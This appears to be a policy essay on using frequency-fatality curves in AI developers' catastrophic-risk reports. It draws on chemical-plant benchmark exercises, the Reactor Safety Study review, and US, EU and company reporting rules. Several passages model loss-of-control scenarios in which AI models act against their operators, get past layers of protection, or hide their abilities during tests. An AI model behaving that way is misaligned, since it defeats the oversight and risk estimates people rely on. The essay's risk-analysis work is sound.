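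A curve drawn through median forecasts can misrepresent the forecasters' own curves, even when the same people answer both questions. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 1%, 0.02% and 0.4% respectively. The medians are 2% and 0.4%, which gives a slope of about −0.7. But the forecasters' own slopes are 0, −2 and −1.4, so the median curve is flatter than two of the three. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem when it calculated how much of all catastrophic risk the experts attributed to AI. It calculated each expert's share first and then took the median, which was about 67% under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress.

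The comparison with the British line also depends on what each figure covers. HSE published its limit for exactly 50 deaths, so the top row needs no extrapolation. That row puts AI at 200 times the limit, but the limit is for one industrial site and the forecast is for AI worldwide. If Britain's 1,400 major hazard sites were each exactly at the limit, they would together have about seven times as many accidents of that size as the experts expect from AI.

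No such argument brings the larger catastrophes below the extended line. Even if 100 developers shared the risk equally, each would still be at least 220,000 times over the line at 800 million deaths. The limits on individual risk give a less extreme result. The trial curve's 910,000 deaths a year would give everyone alive a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 9,000, slightly above the 1 in 10,000 that HSE treated as the upper boundary for members of the public.

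A company also can't work out its own share of the risk from these forecasts, because none of the questions mentions a developer and equal shares are only an assumption. Revenue or number of users would be a poor way to divide the tail, since a company with few users might build the model that escapes human control. Forecasts to 2050 or 2100 are mostly about AI models that don't exist yet, whereas a developer has to report on the ones it has.

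### What a better survey would ask

A survey meant to produce a curve would ask each person for the probability of reaching each of a series of death tolls, for the same hazard and over the same period. *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, a page on the forecasting platform Metaculus, contains a draft question of this kind, on whether an AI system acting on its own will cause at least 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million deaths before 2050. The survey form should reject probabilities that rise with the death toll, since any event that kills at least 1,000 people also kills at least 100. For a company's report, the series would have to continue to 8 billion deaths, and the period would be one year.

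The question put to forecasters should count only deaths and specify how close together in time they must be to count as one event. It also needs a baseline. Forecasters could give one curve assuming the company releases its model and another assuming it doesn't, and the difference would be the company's contribution. If the answer depends on how fast AI progresses, they should also give a probability for each scenario of AI progress.

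For small accidents, the survey should ask for the expected number per year instead of the chance of at least one. A 99% chance corresponds to 4.6 events a year and a 99.9% chance to 6.9, but few people can tell those two chances apart.

The far right of the curve is harder to estimate because people are bad at expressing very small chances. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked members of the public about human extinction, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament research, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". A survey could at least give each version to half its participants and publish both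 curves. An error as large as the gap between the public's two answers, a factor of 750,000, would still leave the superforecasters' extinction point about 50 times above the extended British line, but it would make the slope of the tail meaningless.

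## How far apart estimates of the same curve can fall

Forecasters who disagree about AI may be answering slightly different questions. European researchers tested how much analysts disagree when the question is the same by asking several teams to assess the risks of the same chemical plant and comparing the results.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the first such exercise from 1988 to 1990. Eleven teams analysed an ammonia storage facility and reached very different results. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, report that the organisers couldn't trace the causes of these differences in enough detail. The exercise didn't cover F-N curves, according to a project record on CORDIS, the European Union's research database.

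The second exercise, which ran from 1998 to 2001, did compare F-N curves. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams, including one from HSE, analysed another ammonia store, with a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and equipment for unloading ships and trucks. The teams visited the site, received the same documents and could ask the staff questions. The organisers invented the plant's surroundings to conceal its identity. They also put more people close to it than European practice would allow, so that differences between the teams would be easier to see.

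Six of the seven teams drew F-N curves. The seventh counted safety barriers instead of estimating frequencies. At a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the death tolls on the six curves ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team. Abrahamsson (2002) notes in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* that the frequency estimates for accidents with 100 or more deaths also differed by two orders of magnitude.

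Whether this spread changes the result depends on the limit. At a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the Dutch limit allows ten deaths, and all six curves were above it. The British limit allows 1,000 deaths at that frequency, and one curve was above it and five were below.

### Where the differences came from

The teams also estimated the frequencies of the same 11 accidents. After the first round, they agreed on some common inputs, such as the length of each pipe, and recalculated. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest.

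| Accident | First round | With common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a ship's tank | 250 | 250 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the first-round spread for pipes came from misunderstandings. The teams had analysed between 10 and 1,000 metres of the same feed pipe. One team assumed that the 10-inch pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was in use all year. After the teams settled such details, the estimates for all five pipes agreed to within a factor of 50.

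The unloading arm is a harder case. One team divided the failure into four causes, including a truck moving off while still connected. It found published data for only one cause and guessed the other three, and the guesses made up most of the total. Its estimate was 350 times the next highest. Lauridsen and colleagues call this figure exceptionally pessimistic, and without it the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest. But the other five teams may have agreed because they all left something out, and the exercise had no accident record that could settle the matter. An AI developer with no data on a possible route to harm has the same choice. It can include a guess that makes its estimate look alarmist, or omit the route and produce an estimate closer to everyone else's.

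The estimates of consequences also varied widely. The share of refrigerated ammonia expected to evaporate after a spill onto water ranged from 8% to 60% across the teams. The distance at which they expected the gas to kill 1% of people in light wind ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The teams also interpreted "catastrophic rupture" of the large tank differently. Some assumed that all the ammonia would enter the air at once, others that the outer concrete wall would hold it, and one that 40% of the roof would fail. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty. "Loss of control" of an AI model is at least as vague as "catastrophic rupture", so two developers could publish very different curves for it even if they agreed on all the facts.

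The teams agreed more closely on which accidents were most and least likely. In the first round, all six put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. Even this agreement weakened when one team then raised its estimate more than 600-fold, making the rupture the fourth most likely of its 11 accidents.

One team's stated uncertainty would probably not have shown how widely the teams' estimates differed. Lauridsen and colleagues report that in an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, the teams' own error ranges were significantly narrower than the differences between their estimates.

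Common instructions can bring the results closer together. In *Benchmark risk analysis models*, Ale, Golbach and colleagues (2002) compared five sets of tools on an imaginary Dutch plant and asked everyone to follow the official guidelines. All the participants deviated from them somewhere, yet most results were within a factor of ten of each other. Ale and colleagues thought it would be difficult to do much better unless the law required analysts to follow the guidelines. The Dutch government later prescribed a single model. In *Trends, problems and outlook in risk assessments*, Pasman and Fabiano call this scientifically unsatisfactory, partly because it gives analysts less reason to improve the model. Abrahamsson points out that a regulator who prescribes the models also takes some responsibility for their errors. This is a benefit of prescription, because it makes clear who has to correct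 the model when it is wrong.

### The review of the Reactor Safety Study

In 1977 the NRC asked seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the *Reactor Safety Study*, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, couldn't tell whether its probability of a core melt was too high or too low. But they were certain that its error ranges were too narrow, though they declined to say by how much. The study had claimed to be accurate to within a factor of five. Data were thin, the study had handled failures with a common cause badly, and its team had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others.

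The reviewers' best example concerns the control rods that shut a reactor down. The study's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does, they fail together once in a million attempts. The team multiplied these two probabilities and took the square root, which gave one in a billion.

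Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". A simple average of the two probabilities is about one in two million, 500 times higher than the study's figure. The square-root method gives an absurdly optimistic model as much influence as a plausible one. If the optimistic model's probability had been a million times lower still, the study's figure would have fallen a thousandfold, while the simple average would hardly have changed.

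During a test at a reactor in Germany, operators had found the shutdown system out of order. From this one failure in 659 reactor-years of experience, NRC staff estimated that the system would fail about 6 in every 100,000 times it was needed, which was four to five times the study's estimate.

The study's team also mishandled rare accidents. They sorted releases of radioactivity into categories by size and added to each category 10% of the probability of its neighbours. In the rarest categories, this addition was far larger than the original figure. The reviewers called the procedure "plain wrong", although it had little effect on the overall result.

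The nuclear industry responded more favourably to the study, but not to its error ranges. A contractor wrote *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* to compare the review with earlier work for the Electric Power Research Institute. It concludes that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high, and that its error ranges were too small by a factor of 13. The two sides disagreed about the height of the curve but agreed that the range around it was too narrow. According to WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, the NRC said after the review that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

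### The prediction and the operating record

The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's commercial reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the expected number of core melts at that rate is about one. Three accidents have melted reactor cores, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the expected number is one, the chance of three or more is about 8%. The record therefore suggests a rate about three times the study's figure, but it doesn't rule the figure out.

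The comparison is rough, because the study examined only American designs, and Chernobyl's design was very different. American reactors have had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one over that period was about 22%. The total also depends on whether we count accidents or reactors. One tsunami led to three core meltdowns at Fukushima, so the world total is three accidents but five reactors.

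The accident at Three Mile Island supports Lewis and colleagues' view of how to use such studies. They had complained that the NRC was neglecting the study's finding that small coolant leaks and human errors contributed heavily to the risk. Six months later, coolant escaped through a stuck valve at Three Mile Island and the operators mistakenly reduced the emergency cooling. The study had correctly identified a weak point, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

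None of this tests the tail of the F-N curve. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within a few months, and radiation from the other two accidents caused no early deaths. The study puts the rate of accidents with 1,000 or more deaths at 1 in 100 million per plant per year. At that rate, we would expect one such accident only after about 5,000 times as much operating experience as the world has so far.

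### How to draw the uncertainty

A single curve can't show how uncertain its estimates are. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Kaplan and Garrick proposed drawing a family of curves, each with a stated degree of confidence. If the 95% curve gives a frequency of once in 1,000 years for accidents with 100 or more deaths, the analyst is 95% sure that the true frequency of such accidents is no higher than that.

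The outer loop of a simulation varies the inputs to produce a set of curves. At each death toll, the analyst sorts the curves' frequencies from lowest to highest and marks, for example, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Joining the marks for each percentile gives three new curves. *Uncertainty and Risk Analysis in Fire Safety Engineering* (1998) describes a method of this kind for analysing the risk to people in a burning building.

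The mean curve, which averages the frequencies at each death toll, is usually higher than the median (50th percentile) curve, because a few very high estimates raise a mean much more than a median. Suppose the uncertainty about a frequency is log-normal, as the *Reactor Safety Study* usually assumed. If the 95th percentile is 5 times the median, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If it is 100 times the median, the mean is about 50 times the median, and if it is 1,000 times, the mean is nearly 6,800 times the median. Analysts tend to be least sure of the tail, so the gap usually widens there. The study reported medians, and Lewis and colleagues note that some readers mistook them for means and so thought the study predicted less risk than it did.

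Suppose an AI developer has two models of the same scenario. In both, a deadly event occurs once every 100 years on average, but the light-tailed model has a tail exponent of 1.5 and the heavy-tailed model has one of 0.5. The developer thinks the light-tailed model is 90% likely to be right and the heavy-tailed model 10%.

| Deaths (N) | Light tail (also the median) | Heavy tail (also the 95th percentile) | Mean | Mean divided by median |
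|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 100,000 |

The median curve follows the light-tailed model and doesn't reflect the heavy-tailed one. If the developer thought the heavy-tailed model only 3% likely, the 95th percentile would follow the light-tailed model too, but the mean at a million deaths would still be 30,000 times the median. A developer could then publish the median and a 90% range without showing the model responsible for almost all of the expected deaths. The median of expert forecasts can hide the forecasts of a worried minority in the same way.

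Only the mean curve gives the correct expected fatalities, so it is the better curve to compare with a limit. But it depends on how likely the developer thinks each model is. Changing the 10% to 1% would lower the tail of the mean curve tenfold, and no test can show which percentage is right. A reader who sees both models' curves can at least apply a different percentage.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

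The same averaging applies to the possibility that the whole analysis is mistaken, as in the example of Developer B. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg give the general formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which considers the claim that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth. They split the probability according to whether the argument behind the calculation is sound:

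P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose a developer calculates that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possible flaw adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to the total risk. The total is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. If the developer improved the calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would fall by only 0.01%.

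The reported risk can't fall below the second part of the sum. Because the sum applies at every death toll, the calculated curve adds almost nothing once it drops far enough below that limit. From there on, the reported curve is approximately the curve for a flawed argument multiplied by the chance of a flaw.

American weapons designers made such a mistake in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

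A second argument can lower the floor if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the floor drops to 1 in 10 million. Physicists had such an argument for the collider, since cosmic rays with higher energies have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years. An AI developer would find it harder to produce two independent arguments. If both rely on tests in which the AI model hid its abilities, both are flawed, and the second hardly lowers the floor.

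The weak point is the figure of 1 in 1,000 for the risk if the argument is flawed. Finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't show how dangerous the activity is, because the conclusion may still be true. For a spelling checker, the risk if the argument is flawed is still practically zero, so the floor is too. For a much more capable AI model, people will disagree about that risk for the same reasons they disagree about AI risk in general. The formula is therefore more useful for exposing overconfidence than for producing an estimate. A developer that reports a risk of one in a billion is also claiming that the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk given a flaw is no more than one in a billion, and it should have to defend that claim.

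### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count similar past events, but human extinction by AI has no close precedent. An astronomer can use a well-tested theory to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but there is no such theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, but a forecaster's record on elections or wars doesn't show skill at estimating tiny probabilities, and two forecasters who give 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for the same rare event may have identical records for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk proved negligible.

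In the benchmark exercises, analysts of ammonia tanks had failure data, decades of experience and well-understood physics, and their curves still differed by a factor of 100. There is no reason to expect analysts of AI to agree more closely.

One reply is that the policies Narayanan and Kapoor prefer cover only some of the decisions governments have to make. Reporting incidents and protecting hospitals from cyberattacks are worthwhile at almost any level of AI risk, but delaying a valuable AI model for a year is worthwhile only if the risk is high enough. A government that refuses to delay the model has judged that the risk is low enough, even if it hasn't put a number on it.

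If probabilities are too unreliable to justify restricting a model, a developer's low estimate is also too unreliable to show that its model meets a limit. The disagreement is then about who bears the burden of proof. Sceptics can fairly say that putting the whole burden on developers would let anyone block a technology by imagining a disaster. Supporters of restrictions can reply that chemical companies already have to show that their plants are safe enough, although those companies have far better evidence.

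Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no single estimate of AI extinction should decide a policy. Their argument is weaker against an F-N curve as a whole, because we can test its left side against incidents.

### What incidents could test

The table uses the invented AI model with accident, misuse and loss-of-control scenarios. It shows how long the world would have to go without an event before we could be 95% confident that the true frequency is no higher than the reported one. The last column assumes 100 AI models with the same curve and independent failures.

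| Deaths (N) | Reported yearly frequency | Time needed, one AI model | Time needed, 100 AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 in 10 | 27 years | 3 months |
| 100 | 2.1 in 10,000 | 14,000 years | 140 years |
| 10,000 | 2.1 in a million | 1.4 million years | 14,000 years |
| 1 million | 1.1 in 10 million | 27 million years | 270,000 years |

At the left end of the curve, the estimate can be checked without waiting for a quiet period. It predicts about 11 deadly events a year from the 100 models, so a year with 30 would show that it was too low. At 100 deaths, the record could be enough to reveal a large underestimate within a few years, but not to confirm the reported figure. At higher death tolls, only an enormous error would show up in time to be useful.

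Developers can use near misses to check some of the steps that lead to rarer events. In the accident scenario, the model makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes a year and an automatic check misses ten of them. A developer could verify both numbers within a year, without waiting for a death. In the loss-of-control scenario, the 100 models together would start to act against their operators' wishes about ten times a year. One case would get past the first layer of protection each year, one every ten years past the second, and one every 100 years past the third. A developer could therefore test the first layer fairly soon but would have almost no data for testing the last.

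Developers can also use near misses to check whether the layers fail independently. If two layers each stop nine cases out of ten and fail independently, both should fail in about one case in 100. A developer that saw both fail in five of its first 50 cases would know that something was making them fail together, and that its estimates for the rarer events were too low.

The exponent of the tail would still be a guess, because near misses cause no deaths and so don't show how death tolls are distributed. The near-miss record also goes out of date quickly, since an AI developer may replace its model within a year, whereas reactor operators could learn from decades with similar designs. The developer can combine the records of old and new models only if they behave alike, and a more capable model may be better at getting past the layers of protection that stopped its predecessor.

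## What a reporting rule for AI developers would have to fix

California law already requires large AI developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, and New York will add similar duties in January 2027. Both states define a catastrophe by the number of people harmed, but neither requires developers to estimate how often one might happen. A rule that required an F-N curve would have to settle several questions that these laws leave open, and many of the answers can shift the curve by a factor of ten or more.

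### What developers have to report now

*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A California Assembly committee analysis, apparently of an earlier version of the bill, gives the casualty threshold as more than 100 people.

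HSE's 2001 criterion also starts at 50 people, but it specifies a frequency, once in 5,000 years, while California uses only the words "foreseeable and material". California's figure also includes serious injuries, so an incident that seriously injures three people for each one it kills passes the threshold at 13 deaths.

Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model, but they can meet both requirements without giving any probabilities.

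New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, and it doesn't require a probability either. The main differences are in enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeated violations can cost $3 million each, compared with $1 million.

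The European Union comes closer to an F-N curve. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, developers of the most advanced models estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. They may express the result as a probability distribution or just with a word such as "moderate". One of the code's examples pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, which would be a small area on an F-N graph that showed money instead of deaths.

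The code's rules on estimating and accepting risk don't specify a death toll. Developers compare their estimates with tiers they set beforehand, as the Georgetown University research centre CSET explains. They must define those tiers by capabilities, though they may add risk estimates. So two developers could both comply and still send the AI Office reports with nothing it could plot on the same graph.

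Some companies have named larger death tolls than the two states. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, gave similar figures as examples of a catastrophe. Neither company said how often it would tolerate harm on this scale. Google DeepMind also built its framework on capability thresholds. Touzet and colleagues found in December 2025 that published risk estimates, including those of all three companies, still mostly measured what models can do.

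### The bills before Congress

By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had passed House committees and none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). One of them would require incident reports and outside audits. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill from June that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities. In the Senate, negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

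By early December there were three more ambitious proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before every release.

A regulator could do all of this without asking how likely any given death toll is, unless the final text or later regulations required it. But an official who approves or blocks a model has to judge whether its risk is too high, and a frequency-fatality curve would at least show the assumptions behind that judgement.

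### Which models and which months

Suppose a company's public model causes accidents with 1,000 or more deaths once in 100,000 years on average, and a more capable model that it uses internally causes them ten times as often. A curve for the public model alone would show an eleventh of the company's risk. Under California's current rules, developers publish assessments of the models they release but send summaries about internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

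A filing should therefore give a curve for each model and another for the whole company, including internal use. The company curve also removes most of what a developer would gain by splitting one model into several. The European Commission lets developers write one report for several models if one model's assessment makes no sense without the others, which suggests that its drafters expected models to be hard to separate.

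A reporting rule would have to specify both the period of model use it covers and how long afterwards it counts the resulting harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months because it suits the business calendar, but point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years. Suppose the help that a model gives in 2027 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack, and only a tenth of such attacks would happen before the end of that year. A developer that counts only deaths in 2027 would report a chance of 1 in 100,000, while one that also counts later deaths resulting from that help would report 1 in 10,000.

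The better rule is to count harm from a model's use whenever it occurs, because otherwise the slowest and perhaps most carefully planned attacks would never appear in any year's filing for the model that made them possible. Each annual filing would still cover one year of use. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the developer would also have to estimate how long people will keep using it, since the developer can't withdraw the copies.

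A frequency-fatality curve for society has to show the total yearly risk, but developers might prefer to report a rate per use, much as aviation regulators count failures per flight-hour. If use grew tenfold, the risk per million conversations would stay the same, while the public would face ten times the yearly risk. A rate per use is still useful for comparing two versions of a model.

### One event and its deaths

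Laws in California and New York both use the term "single incident" without defining it. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to attack 40 hospitals over a month, and two patients die at each. Counted as one incident, the campaign kills 80 people and passes the threshold in both laws. If each attack counts separately, none comes near the threshold, and the campaign adds nothing to the F-N curve above two deaths. The average number of deaths per year is the same either way.

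The sensible rule is to count deaths as one event if they have a common cause, such as one group of attackers, one flaw in the model or one outbreak of disease. Each event needs an end date, because a flaw that nobody repairs could keep causing deaths for decades. A regulator could close the event after a year, except for an epidemic, which would remain one event until it ended. Gradual loss of control would still not fit this rule, so a developer would have to describe it separately.

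Counting delayed deaths shifts the curve toward higher death tolls. An attack on a power grid might kill 20 people on the first day and 400 more over the following weeks, as heating and hospital equipment fail, so including the later deaths would multiply the toll by 21. If every toll in a scenario grew by that factor, the frequency at any fixed death toll would be multiplied by 21^a, where a is the exponent of the tail. That is a factor of 96 when a is 1.5, but only 4.6 when a is 0.5. Whether delayed deaths are counted therefore matters most for scenarios with light tails, where a is larger.

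For indirect deaths, Koessler and colleagues start from the legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. They think this test is too broad on its own, because a general-purpose technology contributes slightly to an enormous number of events. A rule could cover only first-order effects, which would include the victims of someone who misuses the model but exclude workers who lose their jobs to AI. People who die in the cold after the attack on the grid should count under such a rule, since they are as much victims of the attack as those who die on the first day.

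### Total risk or added risk

People could cause epidemics before AI existed, so a developer that reported the total frequency of human-caused epidemics would be reporting mostly other people's risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend using the absolute increase that AI causes wherever a risk already existed. A percentage alone can mislead. In their example, a 5% rise in deaths from both heart attacks and shark attacks would add far more heart attack deaths, because heart attacks already kill many more people.

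The difficulty is deciding what the world would be like without the model. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, any one of which gives attackers all the help they need. Together the models raise the frequency of human-caused epidemics from 3 to 4 per 1,000 years. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another, so each company could truthfully report that its model adds no risk. The reported increases would sum to zero, although the three models together cause an extra epidemic every 1,000 years.

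Koessler and colleagues see a related danger if developers also include the models they expect from competitors. Each developer could then behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

SB 53 contains part of a solution. It excludes the risk from information that is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model that the law covers. A developer can therefore exclude the risk from information found in a textbook, but not from information that is otherwise available only through a rival's chatbot. A reporting rule could use the same baseline for the whole curve by comparing the world as it is with a world that has no frontier models.

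Under that baseline, each of the three companies would report the full extra epidemic, so adding their curves would count it three times. This is a smaller problem than all three reporting zero, but a regulator that wanted an industry total would have to remove the duplicates or ask for the total separately.

The curve should leave out the deaths that a model prevents, for example by speeding up vaccine research. Developers may also want to subtract these deaths, but they can report them next to the curve instead. A model that causes one epidemic and prevents an equally deadly one doesn't change the average number of deaths, but the people it kills are different from the people it saves, and a government may want to reduce the harm while keeping the benefit.

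### Safeguards and fixed death tolls

A curve for the model as people use it depends on safeguards that may fail. In the invented misuse scenario, attackers get past the safeguards one time in ten, so the curve without safeguards is ten times higher. If someone published a reliable way around the safeguards and the developer took five weeks to respond, the average frequency for that year would nearly double.

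The EU code already asks developers to compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. A filing should give a frequency-fatality curve for each. The gap between the curves shows how much of the developer's case depends on its safeguards, which outsiders can test more easily than the estimates for rare, very deadly events.

The regulator also has to fix the death tolls at which every developer reports a frequency. A developer that could choose its own might stop at 1,000 deaths or leave out the part of the curve that looks worst. A reporting point at 50 deaths would be close to the threshold in American state law and to the British criterion. The highest reporting point matters more for the average number of deaths, because most expected deaths come from the largest events when the curve has a heavy tail.

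### A sample filing

The following filing is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It covers accident, misuse and loss-of-control scenarios for one year of the AI model's use with safeguards in place. For the low end of each range, the developer divides every scenario's frequency by three and raises its tail exponent by 0.2. For the high end, it multiplies the frequency by three and lowers the exponent by 0.2.

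| Deaths (N) | Central estimate of N or more deaths, per year | Range, per year | Main scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 310 | Accident |
| 1,000 | 1 in 61,000 | 1 in 730,000 to 1 in 5,100 | Misuse |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2.4 million | 1 in 72 million to 1 in 79,000 | Loss of control |
| 10 million | 1 in 31 million | 1 in 2.3 billion to 1 in 410,000 | Loss of control |
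| 1 billion | 1 in 320 million | 1 in 60 billion to 1 in 1.7 million | Loss of control |

The range spans a factor of about 43 at 50 deaths and about 36,000 at a billion deaths, even though the developer has made the same modest changes throughout. A small uncertainty about the exponent has a larger effect as the number of deaths increases.

The central estimates use the developer's best guess for each input, which makes them lower than the mean. If the developer thought the low, central and high cases equally likely, the mean frequency at a billion deaths would be about once in five million years, 63 times the central estimate. A rule would have to require developers to report the mean as well. Otherwise they could publish the table above and leave out most of their own expected deaths.

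Five points don't determine the average death toll very closely. From the central estimates alone, a reader can work out only that events with 50 or more deaths kill between 3.5 and 61 people a year on average. The full curve gives about 18. The last row also combines the death of a billion people with human extinction, which makes up about a third of the events in that row. A sixth row for extinction would separate the two with little extra work.

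The main-scenario column may be the most useful part of the filing. A regulator can see from it that better checks on mistakes would lower the left side of the curve but barely change the right. If another developer with a similar model listed misuse as the main scenario at ten million deaths, the regulator would also know which disagreement to investigate first.

### How much weight the numbers should carry

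Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They argue that a company which has to say in advance how much risk it will accept can't wait to see the estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. A threshold also measures different dangers in the same unit, so a company can notice that it is spending heavily on a small cyber risk while neglecting a larger biological one.

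Touzet and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, outline a stronger role for risk estimates, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with preset tolerances before certifying an AI model for deployment. They leave the level of those tolerances to policymakers. They also found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine estimated probabilities with fixed safety requirements that apply regardless of the estimate. AI developers can offer few guarantees that they meet such fixed requirements, because nobody understands the inner workings of their models well enough.

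The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, says that reliable estimates of AI risk are not yet available. This is hard to dispute for the rare, high-fatality events in the tail of the curve. Ziosi and colleagues also find that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the speed of technical change.

But a company that uses capability thresholds instead still relies on an estimate. When it decides that a model below some level of biological skill needs no extra safeguards, it assumes that the remaining risk is small enough. If it can't say roughly how small, its threshold has the same weakness as a poor risk estimate, and outsiders have less to criticise. The Forum's position is a good reason not to let an estimate alone decide whether a company may release a model, but a weaker reason not to publish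 the estimate.

### Incentives to report low numbers

A developer has an interest in reporting a low curve and can lower it at many points in the risk model. The invented misuse scenario has four inputs: the number of attackers and the chance of success at each of three steps. If the developer halves each input, which is well within honest disagreement, the result is 16 times lower. A reviewer who examined the inputs one at a time might accept them all.

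Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate the probability of each step in a risk scenario, which makes it harder for any one of them to deliberately skew the overall estimate. For a biological attack, one group might estimate how likely attackers are to acquire the agent, and another how likely they are to release it successfully. But the assessors of a later step need to know what kind of attacker has completed the earlier ones. If the groups all assume an average attacker, they will underestimate the chance that the few who complete the hardest step also complete the rest.

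If one developer includes an uncertain scenario and its competitor leaves it out, the more careful company will look more dangerous to the public. The Dutch government addressed differences between analysts by prescribing a single calculation, but no AI risk model is good enough to prescribe yet. A regulator could instead require every developer to cover the same list of scenarios, and have one panel of assessors estimate the inputs that don't depend on the company, such as the number of people who try to make a biological weapon each year. The drafters of the EU code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under its safety chapter, so one panel could plausibly review them all.

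The penalties in current law are too small to change these incentives. A large developer has at least $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of that. Delaying a model because of an honest estimate could easily cost more.

### Outside checking

Outside checks are becoming more common. The White House's SI Force, a federal task force on AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. New York legislators are also considering outside verification in a bill titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

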